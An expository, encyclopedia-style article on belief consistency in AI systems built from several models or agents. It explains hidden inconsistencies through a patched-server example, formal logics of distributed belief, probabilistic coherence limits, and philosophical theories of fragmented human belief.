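# Belief consistency across subsystems and agents in AI systems

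## Beliefs in a system made of parts

An AI system with several parts has belief consistency when everything the parts treat as true could be true at the same time. Inconsistency can be hard to notice because each part's own claims may be consistent even when the claims of different parts cannot all be true together. This has become a practical problem because developers now build many systems from several models, or several running copies of one model, that each work from a different portion of the information. *Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) calls it a problem of state and not only of intelligence, because a stronger model makes better decisions with the information it has but cannot tell what information it is missing.

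Before these systems existed, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) noted in *Embedded Agency* that any realistic agent consists of parts, which can work against each other. They worried mostly about goals. For example, an agent that wants to save the world might create a sub-agent to raise money, and the sub-agent might propose plans that raise money and destroy the world. Beliefs are a separate problem, because parts with exactly the same goal can still have incompatible beliefs about the facts.

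### Propositions, beliefs and credences

A proposition is the true or false claim that a sentence expresses. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" express the same proposition. Two parts of an AI system can likewise store the same proposition in different forms, such as an English sentence and a number in a table, so comparing their text will not always show whether they agree.

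*Belief* (Mandelbaum and Ballarini, 2025) defines belief as the attitude we have when we regard something as true, and adds that believing a claim typically disposes one to act as if it were true. A working definition for AI systems can rest on that second point. A belief is then information that a part of a system treats as true, or as likely to a certain degree, when it answers or acts. Philosophers dispute whether AI systems have beliefs in any fuller sense. Under the working definition, claims in an archive of old logs are not beliefs if no part of the system ever consults them. A model also does not believe a claim it reads in an email if it gives the claim no weight.

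A credence is a degree of belief, usually written as a number from 0 (certainty that the proposition is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). Credences can also conflict. Kotawala (2026), in *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent*, imagines a system in which a research component puts the probability of a Republican victory at 0.6 and a forecasting component puts the probability of a Democratic victory at 0.6. Each number is reasonable alone, but they add up to 1.2, and the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes cannot add up to more than 1. If the system treated these numbers as fair prices for tickets that each pay $1 if the named party wins, it would pay $1.20 for a pair of tickets that can never return more than $1.

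A set of plain beliefs is logically consistent if they could all be true at once. The most obvious failure is an explicit contradiction, where a single part holds both a claim and its denial, or a claim of the form "p and not p". But beliefs can be inconsistent even when none is the denial of another. For example, "The server is in Oslo" and "The server is in Lima" cannot both be true of one machine. When different parts hold beliefs like these, and each part's own beliefs are consistent, the system has a hidden inconsistency.

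### Language models, weights and context windows

Most of the systems discussed here contain a large language model, a program that developers train on huge amounts of text so that it can produce, translate or summarise text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes the model as layers of simple, connected processing units. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes mistakes, and the model later uses the trained weights to answer new questions.

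A language model learns to recite facts as a side effect of learning to predict text, according to *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, a tutorial from Claude's developer, Anthropic. Nobody writes the facts into its weights one at a time, so engineers have no list of its beliefs to check for conflicts.

The other source of a model's information is its context window. This is all the text the model can refer to while it generates a response, including the response itself. It holds the user's question, the developer's instructions, any attached documents and search results. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to working memory. Anthropic's largest windows hold up to a million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), about three times the length of *Moby-Dick*.

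An instance is one running copy of a model together with the text in its context window. A company can run many instances from the same weights at once. These instances share whatever training put into the weights, but nothing else unless text is passed between them. For example, one instance might read a report that a server has received a security fix, while another reads a log of a fault in the same server. If a user asks each whether the server is safe, the first may well answer yes and the second no, even though they are the same model and neither has malfunctioned.

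### How systems come to have parts

The parts inside a single model are hard to separate. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which reviews studies of models' internal activity, describes belief, intent, truthfulness and instruction-following as overlapping features with no separate place for each. Some of those studies suggest that signals related to the truth can be present inside a model even while its output is a hallucination, or false information presented as fact. If so, one mechanism may carry information that the mechanism producing the answer does not use. "Subsystem", meaning a part of a system that stores or processes information partly on its own, is therefore a rough term inside a model. The term is much clearer when it refers to modules that engineers built deliberately. ChatGPT, as Bengio and colleagues point out,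 combines several models of different sizes with a chat interface, content processing and web access.

Parts can also be separate agents. An AI agent, in the definition of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), can make plans, carry out tasks with many steps and act on its surroundings, for example by creating files or delegating work to other agents, with little or no human oversight. A common arrangement has a lead, the agent that divides a task and writes the result, and several workers, which each do one portion and report back. In Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code*, a guide to the company's coding tool, each worker is an isolated instance with its own context window. It starts without the history of the main conversation and returns only its result, and the workers cannot talk to one another. (Anthropic offers a separate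 and more expensive feature, agent teams, for work that requires it.)

This isolation is useful because a reviewer that starts fresh does not inherit the assumptions of whoever wrote the code. OpenAI's *Subagents*, the documentation for a similar feature, recommends that workers return summaries instead of raw output, because a main conversation full of logs and exploration notes becomes less reliable. Developers therefore have reasons to keep agents separate, even though separation lets their beliefs diverge, and larger context windows alone will not remove it.

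A summary can leave out the detail that would reveal a contradiction. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency*, edited collections of business documents so that some figures conflicted, then had teams of agents review them. For example, two workers might receive documents that give different revenues for the same company and year. Neither figure looks unusual by itself, and a worker can summarise its own documents accurately without including it. The lead then loses its only chance to notice the conflict.

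A third way to build a system of parts is to connect a model to external memory and tools. The surrounding code, called a harness, assembles the model's context, carries out its tool calls and decides which of them take effect. The model can then search the web or a company database before it answers, and write notes for later. In the Anthropic tutorial, Claude records a user's preference on Tuesday, and on Thursday a new instance finds the note in its context before the first message arrives. When a long conversation nears the limit of the context window, the application can ask the model for a summary and replace the conversation with it. This step, known as compaction, may drop details.

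Such a system keeps information of different ages in several places: weights from training, a note from Tuesday, a database that somebody changed this morning. Updating one does not update the others. A folder of notes behaves like the sentences in a comparison between maps and sentences that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives from a debate about human minds. Moving a mountain farther north on a map automatically changes its distance from the north coast, but changing a sentence about how far the mountain is from the river leaves every other sentence as it was until someone works out the consequences.

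### The patched server

Imagine an AI system that looks after a company's servers. The maker of the operating system has found a security flaw and released a patch, and three parts of the AI system each hold a belief relevant to one server.

| Part | What it treats as true | In letters |
|---|---|---|
| Security agent | This server is patched. | p |
| Policy module | Every patched server has restarted since, so if this one is patched, it has restarted. | if p then q |
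| Log agent | This server has not restarted. | not q |

Any two of the three beliefs could be true together, but all three cannot. No part directly denies what another holds, since the security agent has no belief about restarts, the log agent has none about patches, and the policy module has no information about this server. The security agent's and policy module's beliefs together imply that the server has restarted, which contradicts the log agent's belief. No part of the system holds both of the beliefs needed to draw that conclusion.

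The conflict arises because the policy module treats it as a fact that patched servers restart. A rule that they *must* restart would conflict with nothing, since a server that had not restarted would be in breach of the rule.

The example is realistic. A patch to the core of an operating system can be on the disk and have no effect, because the old core stays in the computer's memory until the machine restarts. The IT company Tiger Computing writes that many systems had the fix for a Linux flaw called Copy Fail installed but remained fully exploitable. When the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned about a flaw in Windows servers, it advised applying the emergency update and then rebooting, according to ITPro's *CISA issues alert after botched Windows Server patch exposes critical flaw*. The Missouri Office of Administration's *CC Enterprise Patch Management*, a state policy, also distinguishes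 between an installed patch and one that has taken effect.

If the system acts on all three beliefs, the security agent closes the ticket for the flaw. The policy module counts the server as restarted and lifts the temporary network block that administrators had put in place. The log agent records that the server has run for a long time without interruption, which is usually a sign of good health. Each step is reasonable given the belief behind it, but together they leave the server exposed while the company's records show it as safe. A manager who asks whether the server has restarted will also get a different answer depending on which part of the system handles the question.

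The conflict does not show which belief is false. The log may have a gap, or the security agent may have relied on a report of an installation that later failed. The policy module's generalisation may also be wrong, since a patch to an application such as a web server usually requires restarting only that service, as Tiger Computing also notes.

### Inconsistency, error, ignorance and lying

The system in the patched-server example got something wrong, but inconsistency is not the same as error, and a consistent set of beliefs can contain any number of false ones. Suppose the log agent mixes up two machines and comes to believe that this server has restarted. All three beliefs are now consistent, but the server is as exposed as before. This is arguably worse, because there is no longer a conflict to reveal the mistake. Finding a conflict is useful because inconsistent claims cannot all be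 true, so it proves that there is a mistake somewhere before anyone has inspected the machine.

Ignorance is a lack of belief. Mandelbaum and Ballarini separate several ways of not believing a claim: one can believe its negation, suspend judgement, or never have formed any attitude to it. The log agent has never formed an attitude about the patch, so its silence is not a denial. If its records had ended a week earlier, it would have had no view about the restart either, and the system would have been ignorant on that point but consistent. New information can remedy ignorance, but making an inconsistent set of beliefs consistent requires removing or changing a belief already in it.

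Lying is different again. A liar asserts something they take to be false, usually to make somebody else believe it, and can do so with entirely consistent beliefs. In the server example, every part reports what it treats as true. People who see two incompatible answers from one product may still suspect deceit. Anthropic mentions the same suspicion about ordinary wrong answers, which it attributes mostly to missing, incorrect or low-quality context. An AI system might deceive someone, but a contradiction between two of its parts is poor evidence of that until one knows what information each part had.

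The server example was invented, and its three beliefs were visible and labeled with letters. Can real AI systems get into the same condition, and in which of their parts? If they can, how does anyone find and repair a conflict that no single part can detect? People also keep some of their beliefs apart, and sometimes deceive themselves by doing so. Does a divided AI system resemble human self-deception, or does it only look that way from outside?

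## How beliefs can conflict without a contradiction

The three beliefs about the patched server cannot all be true, yet no part of the system believes a contradiction. This is possible because a system, or a person, can believe p and believe not-p without believing the single claim "p and not-p". Johnston (2022), in *Contradictions and the structure of reasoning*, retells a story from the philosopher Tamar Gendler, who forgot to bring her wallet to a conference, borrowed money from a friend, and then looked for her wallet to put the money in. For a moment she seems to have believed both that she had her wallet with her and that she did not. It is hard to imagine her thinking "I have my wallet and I do not have it".

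### The step from two beliefs to one

An agent that believes p and believes not-p must also believe "p and not-p" only if its beliefs follow a conjunction rule, by which anyone who believes two claims also believes the two joined by "and". Standard logics of belief include this rule, and it seems harmless for an agent that keeps all its beliefs in one place. Fagin and Halpern dropped it in *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning* (1985). They modelled an agent as a "society of minds", each with its own cluster of beliefs, and let the clusters contradict each other. The agent believes a claim if at least one cluster supports it. In the 1988 version of the paper, an agent can therefore believe p and believe not-p, but it can never believe "p and not-p", because each cluster is internally consistent.

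The same logic describes groups. In *Somebody Knows*, Ågotnes and Wáng (2021) point out that a sentence about what a group knows can have several meanings. (They use "know" loosely, to include false belief.) "The students know that the exam is today" normally means that every student knows. "The police know who the killer is" means that at least one officer does. "The burglars know how to open the safe" may mean only that they know it together, because one burglar knows where the safe is and another knows the combination. Ågotnes and Wáng found that "somebody in a group of n agents believes it" obeys the same logic as "one agent with at most n clusters believes it". One definition can therefore cover both a single system with divided subsystems and a team of separate agents.

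In the server example, no single part of the system believes that the server has restarted, so the system does not believe it in the sense that applies to the police. The security agent and the policy module do believe it in the burglars' sense, since their two beliefs together imply it. Ågotnes and Wáng show that one agent can believe p and another can believe "if p then q" while no agent believes q.

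A system can keep each claim in a different part only if it has at least as many parts as claims. If a system has two parts, and each of three claims is believed by at least one of them, then one part must believe at least two of the claims. The server example has three claims and three parts, which is just enough. If engineers merged the security agent and the policy module into one program, that program would have both premises and could conclude that the server had restarted. The log agent would still believe that it had not, and anyone who compared the two would see an ordinary disagreement.

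### Why a contradiction spreads

Classical logic gives a strong reason to care whether anything joins the beliefs. From a claim and its denial, it allows a proof of every sentence whatsoever. Suppose one program accepts both that the server has restarted and that it has not:

1. The server has restarted.
2. So the server has restarted or the backups are empty. (An "or" sentence is true if either side is true.)
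3. The server has not restarted.
4. So the backups are empty. (Line 3 rules out one side of line 2, which leaves the other.)

The proof doesn't depend on any facts about the backups, so the same four lines would also prove that they are full. Logicians call this explosion. As Johnston notes, it makes inconsistent premises useless within classical logic, because a proof from them gives no reason to accept its conclusion.

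Separation blocks the argument at line 3. A part that believes only that the server has restarted can get as far as line 2, and a part that believes only that it has not restarted cannot derive line 2. Each part can still apply classical logic to its own beliefs. But separation also blocks good inferences in the same way, including the one that would have led the security agent to expect a restart.

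Few real programs would run the four-line proof. A language model that finds two contradictory lines in its context may pick one or mention both, but is unlikely to derive unrelated claims about backups from them. Explosion is mainly a problem when describing what a whole system believes. If the description combines the parts' beliefs and applies classical logic, then a system with one small conflict about one server "believes" everything, and so does a system whose records are complete nonsense.

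### Possible worlds and distributed belief

Each part's beliefs can be described more exactly by the possible worlds they rule out. In logic, a possible world is a complete way things might be. Only two facts matter in the server example, so four worlds are enough. Each world has a two-digit label. The first digit is 1 if the server is patched, and the second is 1 if it has restarted.

| World | Patched | Restarted | Security agent | Policy module | Log agent |
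|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | yes | yes | allows | allows | rules out |
| 10 | yes | no | allows | rules out | allows |
| 01 | no | yes | rules out | allows | rules out |
| 00 | no | no | rules out | allows | allows |

The security agent allows the worlds {10, 11}, the policy module allows {11, 01, 00}, and the log agent allows {10, 00}. The security agent and the policy module share only 11, the policy module and the log agent share only 00, and the security agent and the log agent share only 10. No world is in all three sets.

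Each shared world matches one of the possible mistakes described earlier. The log agent is wrong in world 11, the security agent in world 00 and the policy module in world 10.

Intersecting the sets gives an exact way to combine beliefs. Liau's *A Modal Logic Framework for Multi-agent Belief Fusion* defines a group's distributed belief as whatever is true in every world that all of its members allow. World 11 is the only world that both the security agent and the policy module allow, so together they have the distributed belief that the server has restarted. Adding the log agent leaves no worlds. Every claim is then trivially true in all the remaining worlds, so the group believes every claim, which is a new form of explosion. Liau, who wanted software agents to combine information from web pages of uneven quality, concludes that such a merged result is useless for further reasoning.

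The condition introduced earlier as hidden inconsistency can now have an exact definition. Let the system have n parts, and let Wᵢ be the set of worlds that part i allows. The system has a hidden inconsistency if

- every Wᵢ contains at least one world, and
- no world belongs to all of W₁, W₂, …, Wₙ.

The first condition means that each part is consistent, and the second that the system is not. The definition includes the case where one part believes p and another believes not-p, since their two sets do not overlap. It also includes conflicts that require any number of parts. *Contextuality* (Abramsky, 2020) gives a chain of claims in which the first variable equals the second, the second equals the third, and so on to the last, which is the opposite of the first. Together the claims are inconsistent, but removing any one makes the rest consistent. If each part holds a different claim, checking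 every pair of parts, or every group of ten, can miss the conflict in a longer chain.

The definition is idealised in two ways. Representing a part's beliefs as a set of worlds commits the part to every logical consequence of those beliefs, including ones it would never work out. The list of worlds also includes background assumptions. For example, "The server is in Oslo" and "The server is in Lima" conflict only because no world on the list has one machine in two cities.

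A set of worlds also doesn't record which sentences a part stores. *Graded Distributed Belief* (2025) keeps that information. It merges the agents' belief bases, which are stored collections of claims with strengths attached, into a collective base. The merged base is the group's explicit distributed belief, and whatever follows from it is implicit. In the server example, a plain union of the three bases would contain only three sentences, and "the server has restarted" would follow from them.

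One can also pool the agents' observations before they form beliefs. *Where Common Knowledge Cannot Be Formed, Common Belief Can* (2024) defines a group's distributed belief as what one imaginary agent would believe if it saw everything that any member sees. This kind of distributed belief is always consistent. However, it replaces the members' actual beliefs with the ones they would have formed from a fuller view, so it doesn't show whether their actual beliefs are consistent with each other.

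### Why knowledge cannot conflict in this way

A false claim can be believed but not known, so whatever the parts of a system know must be consistent when combined. The textbook *Reasoning about Knowledge* illustrates pooled knowledge with a game using three cards, A, B and C. Two players take one card each, and the third card stays face down. Suppose player 1 has A and player 2 has B. Player 1 considers two deals possible, (A, B) and (A, C), and player 2 considers (A, B) and (C, B) possible. Only (A, B) is in both sets, so the players together know the whole deal, although neither knows it alone.

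Knowledge never rules out the actual deal, so that deal is always in the intersection, however many players combine what they know. But suppose player 1 misreads her card as B. She then allows (B, A) and (B, C), while player 2, who has correctly read his card as B, still allows (A, B) and (C, B). Each player's beliefs are consistent on their own, but no deal fits both players' beliefs.

A hidden inconsistency always means that at least one part is mistaken, because if every part were right, the actual world would be in the set of worlds that fit each part's beliefs.

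### Credences that agree in pairs

Most parts of an AI system are not certain of anything, so the definition must also cover credences. The election forecasts of 0.6 and 0.6 were a simple case because both were about the same race. Credences can also conflict when the parts agree about everything they have in common.

Suppose three modules each monitor two of three machines, X, Y and Z. The first module finds that X and Y are always either both running or both off. The second finds the same for Y and Z. The third finds that X is running exactly when Z is off. Any two modules have one machine in common, and they agree that it runs half of the time.

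Yet no joint distribution (an assignment of probabilities to the eight possible combinations of X, Y and Z) matches the probabilities from all three modules. If X always equals Y and Y always equals Z, then X always equals Z, but the module that tracks X and Z assigns zero probability to their being equal.

This example is extreme, since all three modules are certain about how their machines are related. A simple test works for less certain modules too. Whenever X differs from Z, Y must differ from at least one of them, because otherwise all three would be equal. So the cases in which X ≠ Z all fall among the cases in which X ≠ Y or Y ≠ Z. The probability that at least one of two things happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, which gives

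P(X ≠ Z) ≤ P(X ≠ Y) + P(Y ≠ Z).

Now suppose the modules report that X and Y differ 10% of the time, Y and Z differ 10% of the time, and X and Z differ 50% of the time. These reports fail the test because 0.5 is more than 0.1 + 0.1. Yet no single number looks wrong. Even the 50% figure is what we would expect if X and Z were unrelated machines that each ran half of the time.

The test misses some conflicts. If each module reported that its two machines never match, the numbers would pass, because 1 is less than 1 + 1. But three machines that can only be on or off cannot all differ from one another. A more general rule from *Logical Bell Inequalities* (2012), by Abramsky and Lucien Hardy, covers this case. It applies to any N claims that cannot all be true. In every possible world at least one of them is false, so their probabilities of being false must add up to at least 1, and their probabilities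 of being true to at most N − 1. The three "never match" reports total 3, which exceeds the limit of 2.

The rule also applies to the patched server when "if p then q" means "either the server is not patched or it has restarted". If each part gives its own claim a credence of 0.9, the total of 2.7 exceeds the limit of 2, so the conflict remains. Making the parts less sure can remove the conflict. At 0.6 each, the total is 1.8, and one probability distribution can fit all three credences.

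*Classical logic, classical probability, and quantum mechanics* (2020) tightens the limit. If at most K of the claims can be true together, their probabilities cannot add up to more than K. For example, three modules might each follow a different candidate in an election with one winner, and each give their candidate a 0.5 chance of winning. The total of 1.5 is within the limit of N − 1 = 2 but exceeds the correct limit of 1, since only one candidate can win. Any two of these forecasts are compatible, but all three together are not. The paper also reports that rules of this form are complete, meaning that credences that satisfy all of them have a joint distribution.

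### When agreement between parts is enough

Agreement between every pair of parts sometimes guarantees that all their credences fit into one joint distribution. *Consistent Families of Measures and Their Extensions* (Vorob'ev, 1962) gives the exact condition. It depends only on which part covers which variables, so a designer can check it before seeing any numbers. The designer crosses out every variable that only one part covers, then drops a part if another part covers all its remaining variables, and repeats these steps until neither applies. If nothing is left, pairwise agreement is always enough. Otherwise, some set of credences agrees in every pair but has no joint distribution.

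If one module observes X and Y and another observes Y and Z, the procedure removes everything. Adding a third module that observes X and Z creates a cycle. Every variable then belongs to two modules, and the procedure can't remove anything.

*Consistency, Acyclicity, and Positive Semirings* (Atserias and Kolaitis, 2020) describes the safe arrangements as acyclic, which roughly means that they contain no such loops. Database researchers proved a matching theorem in 1983, apparently without knowing Vorob'ev's. They asked whether several tables that agree on their common columns could all have come from one big table. Atserias and Kolaitis proved a single theorem that covers both results.

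In the patched server example, the beliefs are inconsistent as a whole even though every pair of parts is compatible. There is also no loop, since the security agent covers only p, the log agent covers only q, and the policy module covers both. This does not contradict Vorob'ev's theorem, because the theorem requires the parts to give the same probability to whatever they share, and the policy module assigns no probability to whether this server is patched. If it adopted the security agent's probability, it would have to conclude that the server had restarted, and would openly disagree with the log agent. The conflict stays hidden here because a part has no opinion, whereas in the example of the three machines it stays hidden even though every part has a full opinion about what it covers.

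Logic without probabilities has a similar result, which Abramsky takes from the logician Abraham Robinson. If two bodies of belief are inconsistent with each other, there is always some sentence in their shared vocabulary that one implies and the other contradicts, though finding it may take work. Three bodies of belief can be inconsistent together even when no two of them have such a sentence.

Much of the recent mathematics comes from quantum physics. Abramsky and Brandenburger (2011), in *The Sheaf-Theoretic Structure Of Non-Locality and Contextuality*, consider two experimenters who each choose one of two measurements on their half of a physical system. Nobody can make all four measurements at once, so the results come as four tables, one for each pair of choices. The tables agree wherever they overlap, but in a standard example they give probabilities of 1, ¾, ¾ and ¾ to four claims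 that cannot all be true. Under any single probability distribution over all four measurements, those probabilities would add up to at most 3, and here they add up to 3¼.

Physicists have confirmed results of this kind in experiments, and none of the tables is wrong. Abramsky draws the usual conclusion that the measured quantities have no definite values independent of the choice of measurements. That conclusion does not apply to a server, which has either restarted or not, regardless of which log an agent reads. So if the parts describe the same facts at the same time and there is no joint distribution, at least one part is mistaken.

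### The preface and the lottery

A single reasonable believer can also hold beliefs that are each sensible but cannot all be true. In the preface paradox, which the logician David Makinson published in 1965, an author believes every claim in her book after years of careful work. *Fragmentation and the Preface Paradox* (Lai, 2025) calls her Anna. Anna also knows that she makes mistakes, so she writes in the preface that the book contains at least one error.

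Suppose the book makes 100 claims, Anna's credence in each is 0.99, and they are independent, meaning that an error in one doesn't change the probability of errors in the others. The probability that all of them are true is 0.99^100, or about 0.37. She should therefore be quite confident in each claim and also think the book probably contains a mistake.

If the claims are not independent, the probability that they are all true could be almost anything. The reasoning in *Logical Bell Inequalities* implies that the probability that N claims are all true is at least the sum of their probabilities minus (N − 1). For Anna's book, that is 99 − 99, or zero. In the lottery paradox, the probability is exactly zero. If a lottery has 100 tickets and one winner, it is reasonable to believe with a credence of 0.99 that any given ticket will lose, but the tickets cannot all lose because one must win.

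Anna's credences are consistent with one another, and so are the lottery player's. In each case, a single joint distribution produces all the credences, whereas no such distribution exists for the three machines. A problem arises only when someone converts each credence of 0.99 into a plain belief and then applies the conjunction rule. Neither case is a hidden inconsistency under the definition above, because in each case the plain beliefs belong to one part and cannot all be true.

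Lai argues that Anna's beliefs are not really inconsistent, even as plain beliefs. In his view, human belief comes in fragments that guide us in different situations, so Anna's beliefs need not all form one consistent set. If she had a single body of belief and perfect access to all of it, she would have no reason to write the preface. He compares her in that case to someone who has written a book with only two claims and remembers the evidence for both, for whom such a preface would be absurd.

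The comparison is not convincing. The short book needs no apology because it makes so few claims: two independent claims at 0.99 are both true with a probability of about 0.98. With 100 such claims, the probability that all are true falls to about 0.37, even for an author who could hold them all in mind at once. Perfect access would help only if it also made her certain of each claim. Johnston seems closer in describing the preface case as a conflict between our reasoning about particular matters and our reasoning about how reliable that reasoning is.

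An AI system could easily reproduce the preface paradox. One module extracts 100 figures from a pile of invoices and stores each as a fact. Another samples the system's past work and reports that about one figure in a hundred is wrong. If both outputs are read as plain beliefs, they probably conflict. There would be no conflict if the system had kept its credence in each figure.

### Conflicts that are only apparent

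Some conflicts disappear once it is clear what each part meant. A common cause is that two parts use the same word differently. If the security agent uses "patched" to mean that the new files are on the disk, while the policy module uses it to mean that the fix has taken effect, then p in the example stood for two different propositions, and all three parts can be right. This doesn't make the server any safer, since the system will still close the ticket too early if it passes the word "patched" between parts as though it had one meaning.

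It is not always clear whether a word has changed its meaning. Johnston counts our thinking of objects both as solid and as mostly empty space among the cases where two ways of looking at the world can produce inconsistent beliefs. One could equally reply that "solid" means something different in everyday speech than in physics.

Differences in precision are a milder problem because they can make compatible reports look inconsistent. Suppose one worker reports revenue of $4 million and another reports $4.03 million. If "$4 million" means any figure that rounds to it, the two reports are compatible. Reports of $4.03 million and $4.08 million do conflict, unless at least one was rounded more coarsely than its digits suggest. Rounding has a similar but smaller effect on credences. Three equally likely outcomes, rounded to 0.33 each, add up to 0.99, but the missing 0.01 comes from rounding and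 doesn't need investigating.

Time is the hardest of these to judge. Johnston observes that if someone claims that lichen is a moss and later denies it, the natural explanation is that they learned something in between. Likewise, "the server had not restarted at nine" and "the server had restarted by ten" can both be true. But a belief, in the working sense, is what a part treats as true when it answers or acts. If the log agent read the log at nine and the system still relies on the answer at eleven, the agent believes at eleven that the server has not restarted, and it does conflict with a part that knows about the restart.

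## Compartmentalised belief as a theory of the mind

Fagin and Halpern's clusters of belief are a formal device, but some philosophers think that human minds work in roughly this way. In their view, which Lai applied to the preface paradox, a person has several bodies of belief, or fragments. Each fragment is consistent and guides what the person says and does only in some circumstances. In the more usual model, a person has one body of belief that guides everything they do on purpose. Egan, in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, compares the usual model to a single map that someone steers by. He compares the fragmented model to an atlas from which the person picks a map for the occasion, an image he takes from the philosopher Seth Yalcin.

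### The street and the railway

In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), David Lewis wrote that he used to believe that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east-west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north-south, and that the two were roughly parallel. By "roughly" he meant to within 20 degrees, so the three beliefs could not all be true. If the first two were true, the directions of the street and the railway would differ by at least 50 degrees.

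Lewis described his beliefs as two overlapping fragments. One contained the belief that the street ran east-west, the other that the railway ran north-south, and both that the street and railway were parallel. He never believed that all three claims were true together. Egan represents the fragments as two sets of possible worlds. In one set the street and the railway both run east-west, and in the other they both run north-south. No world is in both sets, so this is a hidden inconsistency in which the parts are fragments. Lewis had no apparent motive for keeping these beliefs apart. Once he put them together, he immediately decided that the street and the railway both ran roughly northeast-southwest.

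Lewis used the example to argue against logicians who wanted to prevent explosion by weakening the rules of inference. He thought this unnecessary, because keeping the fragments separate already prevents it. As in Fagin and Halpern's later logic, a claim is true according to a person's beliefs if at least one fragment supports it. An inference from a single premise is then always safe, but one that combines premises from different fragments can fail.

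Lewis applied the same idea to encyclopedias and data banks. He mentioned that the logician Nuel Belnap had studied how a question-answering computer could stop contradictions in its data from spreading. But he did not explain what keeps fragments apart, beyond saying that it was something about how a person stores or uses information. Much of the later debate is about whether it is storage or use.

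### Why people miss what follows from their beliefs

Robert Stalnaker used fragments to solve a different problem. His book *Inquiry* (1984) treats a belief state as a set of possible worlds. This implies that people believe every logical consequence of their beliefs and every mathematical truth, since mathematical truths hold in all possible worlds, but real people do not believe all of these things.

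Stalnaker answered that a person can be in several belief states at once, each accounting for their behaviour in different situations, as *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* explains. The person can then believe p in one state and "if p then q" in another without believing q in either, as in the server example.

Egan tells what he says is a true story about a friend from graduate school. The friend was watching a film when a thunderstorm cut the power to the house. The television went dark, so the friend went upstairs to check email on a computer, which didn't turn on either. The friend already knew that the computer needed electricity. In Stalnaker's terms, the belief state that dealt with the television was updated to include the power cut, but the one that guided the trip upstairs was not.

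Different fragments can guide different actions at the same time. Egan adapts another example from Stalnaker, about an expert chess player who cannot explain strategy. The player can win his own game while sincerely giving terrible advice to the people playing beside him. A theory of fragments therefore has to specify which kinds of action each fragment guides, as well as when and where.

### A table of what a person can use

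Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, turned these ideas into a theory of rational choice. Standard decision theory represents a person's beliefs with one credence function, which assigns a credence to every proposition and gives every logical truth a credence of 1. To show why this is a problem, Elga and Rayo imagine that Professor Moriarty will set off a bomb unless Watson solves a hard logic puzzle within seconds. Moriarty has accidentally left the answer on a note. Watson should obviously look at it, but the standard theory implies that he is already certain of the answer and has nothing to gain by looking.

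One might try to require only that people respect obvious entailments, meaning that they never give a claim more credence than something it obviously entails. This fails because obvious steps add up. Suppose A₁ obviously entails A₂, A₂ obviously entails A₃, and so on up to Aₙ. A credence function q that respects every step satisfies

q(A₁) ≤ q(A₂) ≤ … ≤ q(Aₙ),

so it also respects the entailment from A₁ to Aₙ, even if the proof takes many pages.

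Elga and Rayo instead give a person a family of credence functions. Each belongs to a choice condition, which is a type of situation in which the person has to decide what to do. In condition c, the person should choose the action with the highest expected value according to P_c, the credence function for that condition. In a simple version, the expected value of an action a is

EU_c(a) = Σ P_c(w) × U(a, w),

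where the sum covers all possible worlds w, and U(a, w) is how good the result of the action would be in world w. Someone whose beliefs are perfectly unified has only one credence function, and for them this is the ordinary rule.

Their main example is a crossword solver who knows the word "dreamt" and how to spell it, but cannot think of a word to fit four blanks followed by MT. The credences in this table are invented.

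| Choice condition | Credence that "dreamt" is an English word ending in MT | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| Someone asks her, "Is 'dreamt' an English word ending in MT?" | 0.99 | Says yes |
| She sees four blanks followed by MT | 0.05 | Leaves them blank |

Suppose she wins $10 for a right answer, loses $5 for a wrong one, and gets nothing if she doesn't answer. When she hears the question, saying yes has an expected value of 0.99 × $10 − 0.01 × $5 = $9.85. When she sees the blanks, writing "dreamt" has an expected value of 0.05 × $10 − 0.95 × $5 = −$4.25, so she leaves them empty. She can recognise the answer but not produce it, and each choice is rational given the credence in its row.

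Elga and Rayo think she believes that "dreamt" is an English word ending in MT, because they take belief to be a feature of the whole table. On their view, it is right to say that she has a belief if the table predicts enough of the behaviour that people expect from someone who has it. A high credence in one row is not enough, because she would then also believe the opposite, which has a credence of 0.95 in the bottom row. Requiring a high credence in every row would be too strict, because she would then not believe something that she plainly knows. Lewis's simpler rule required only that one fragment support the claim.

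The tables can also distinguish people whom an ordinary description would not. Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, imagine a witness who confidently picks thin, bearded men out of police line-ups but helps an artist draw a fat man with no beard. A second witness picks men without beards but helps draw a bearded man. "Believes that he had a beard and believes that he did not" describes both witnesses equally well, so the police couldn't use it to predict whom either would pick.

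### The argument for more than one body of belief

Egan's case for fragments comes down to two premises and a conclusion:

1. Some information guides part of a person's behaviour but not other behaviour to which it is just as relevant.
2. If the person had a single body of belief, the information would guide both.
3. So the person has more than one body of belief.

Everyday memory offers plenty of evidence that information guides only some behaviour. Egan imagines Lucille, who can't name the youngest von Trapp child in *The Sound of Music* but says "Yes, of course" when someone asks whether it was Gretl. One could object that she had no belief about the name until the question gave her one. Elga and Rayo answer a similar objection by pointing out that something in her earlier state of mind must explain why she agreed so quickly. If it was a memory, a full description of her mind has to include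 which memories she can recall under which conditions, and their tables contain the same kind of information.

A better objection is that some of the behaviour may not come from belief. Gendler may have been acting out of habit when she looked for the wallet she had left at home. She explained the case with a separate state of mind, which she called alief. Elga and Rayo accept that their tables may not suit every case of this kind. The trip to the computer during the power cut is harder to classify, because Egan considers it deliberate, but checking email can easily be a habit too. The witness is a better example because she gives two confident answers to serious questions, but she is imaginary, so the premise needs support from experiments.

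The claim that a single body of belief would guide all the relevant behaviour is more doubtful. One way to deny it is to suppose that the single body is inconsistent. Egan replies that an inconsistent body of belief would not produce the behaviour we see. Someone who always steered by an impossible map of Princeton might choose directions at random or start reading about exotic geometries. Lewis's beliefs would instead have led him to act sometimes as if he had one ordinary map and sometimes as if he had a different one.

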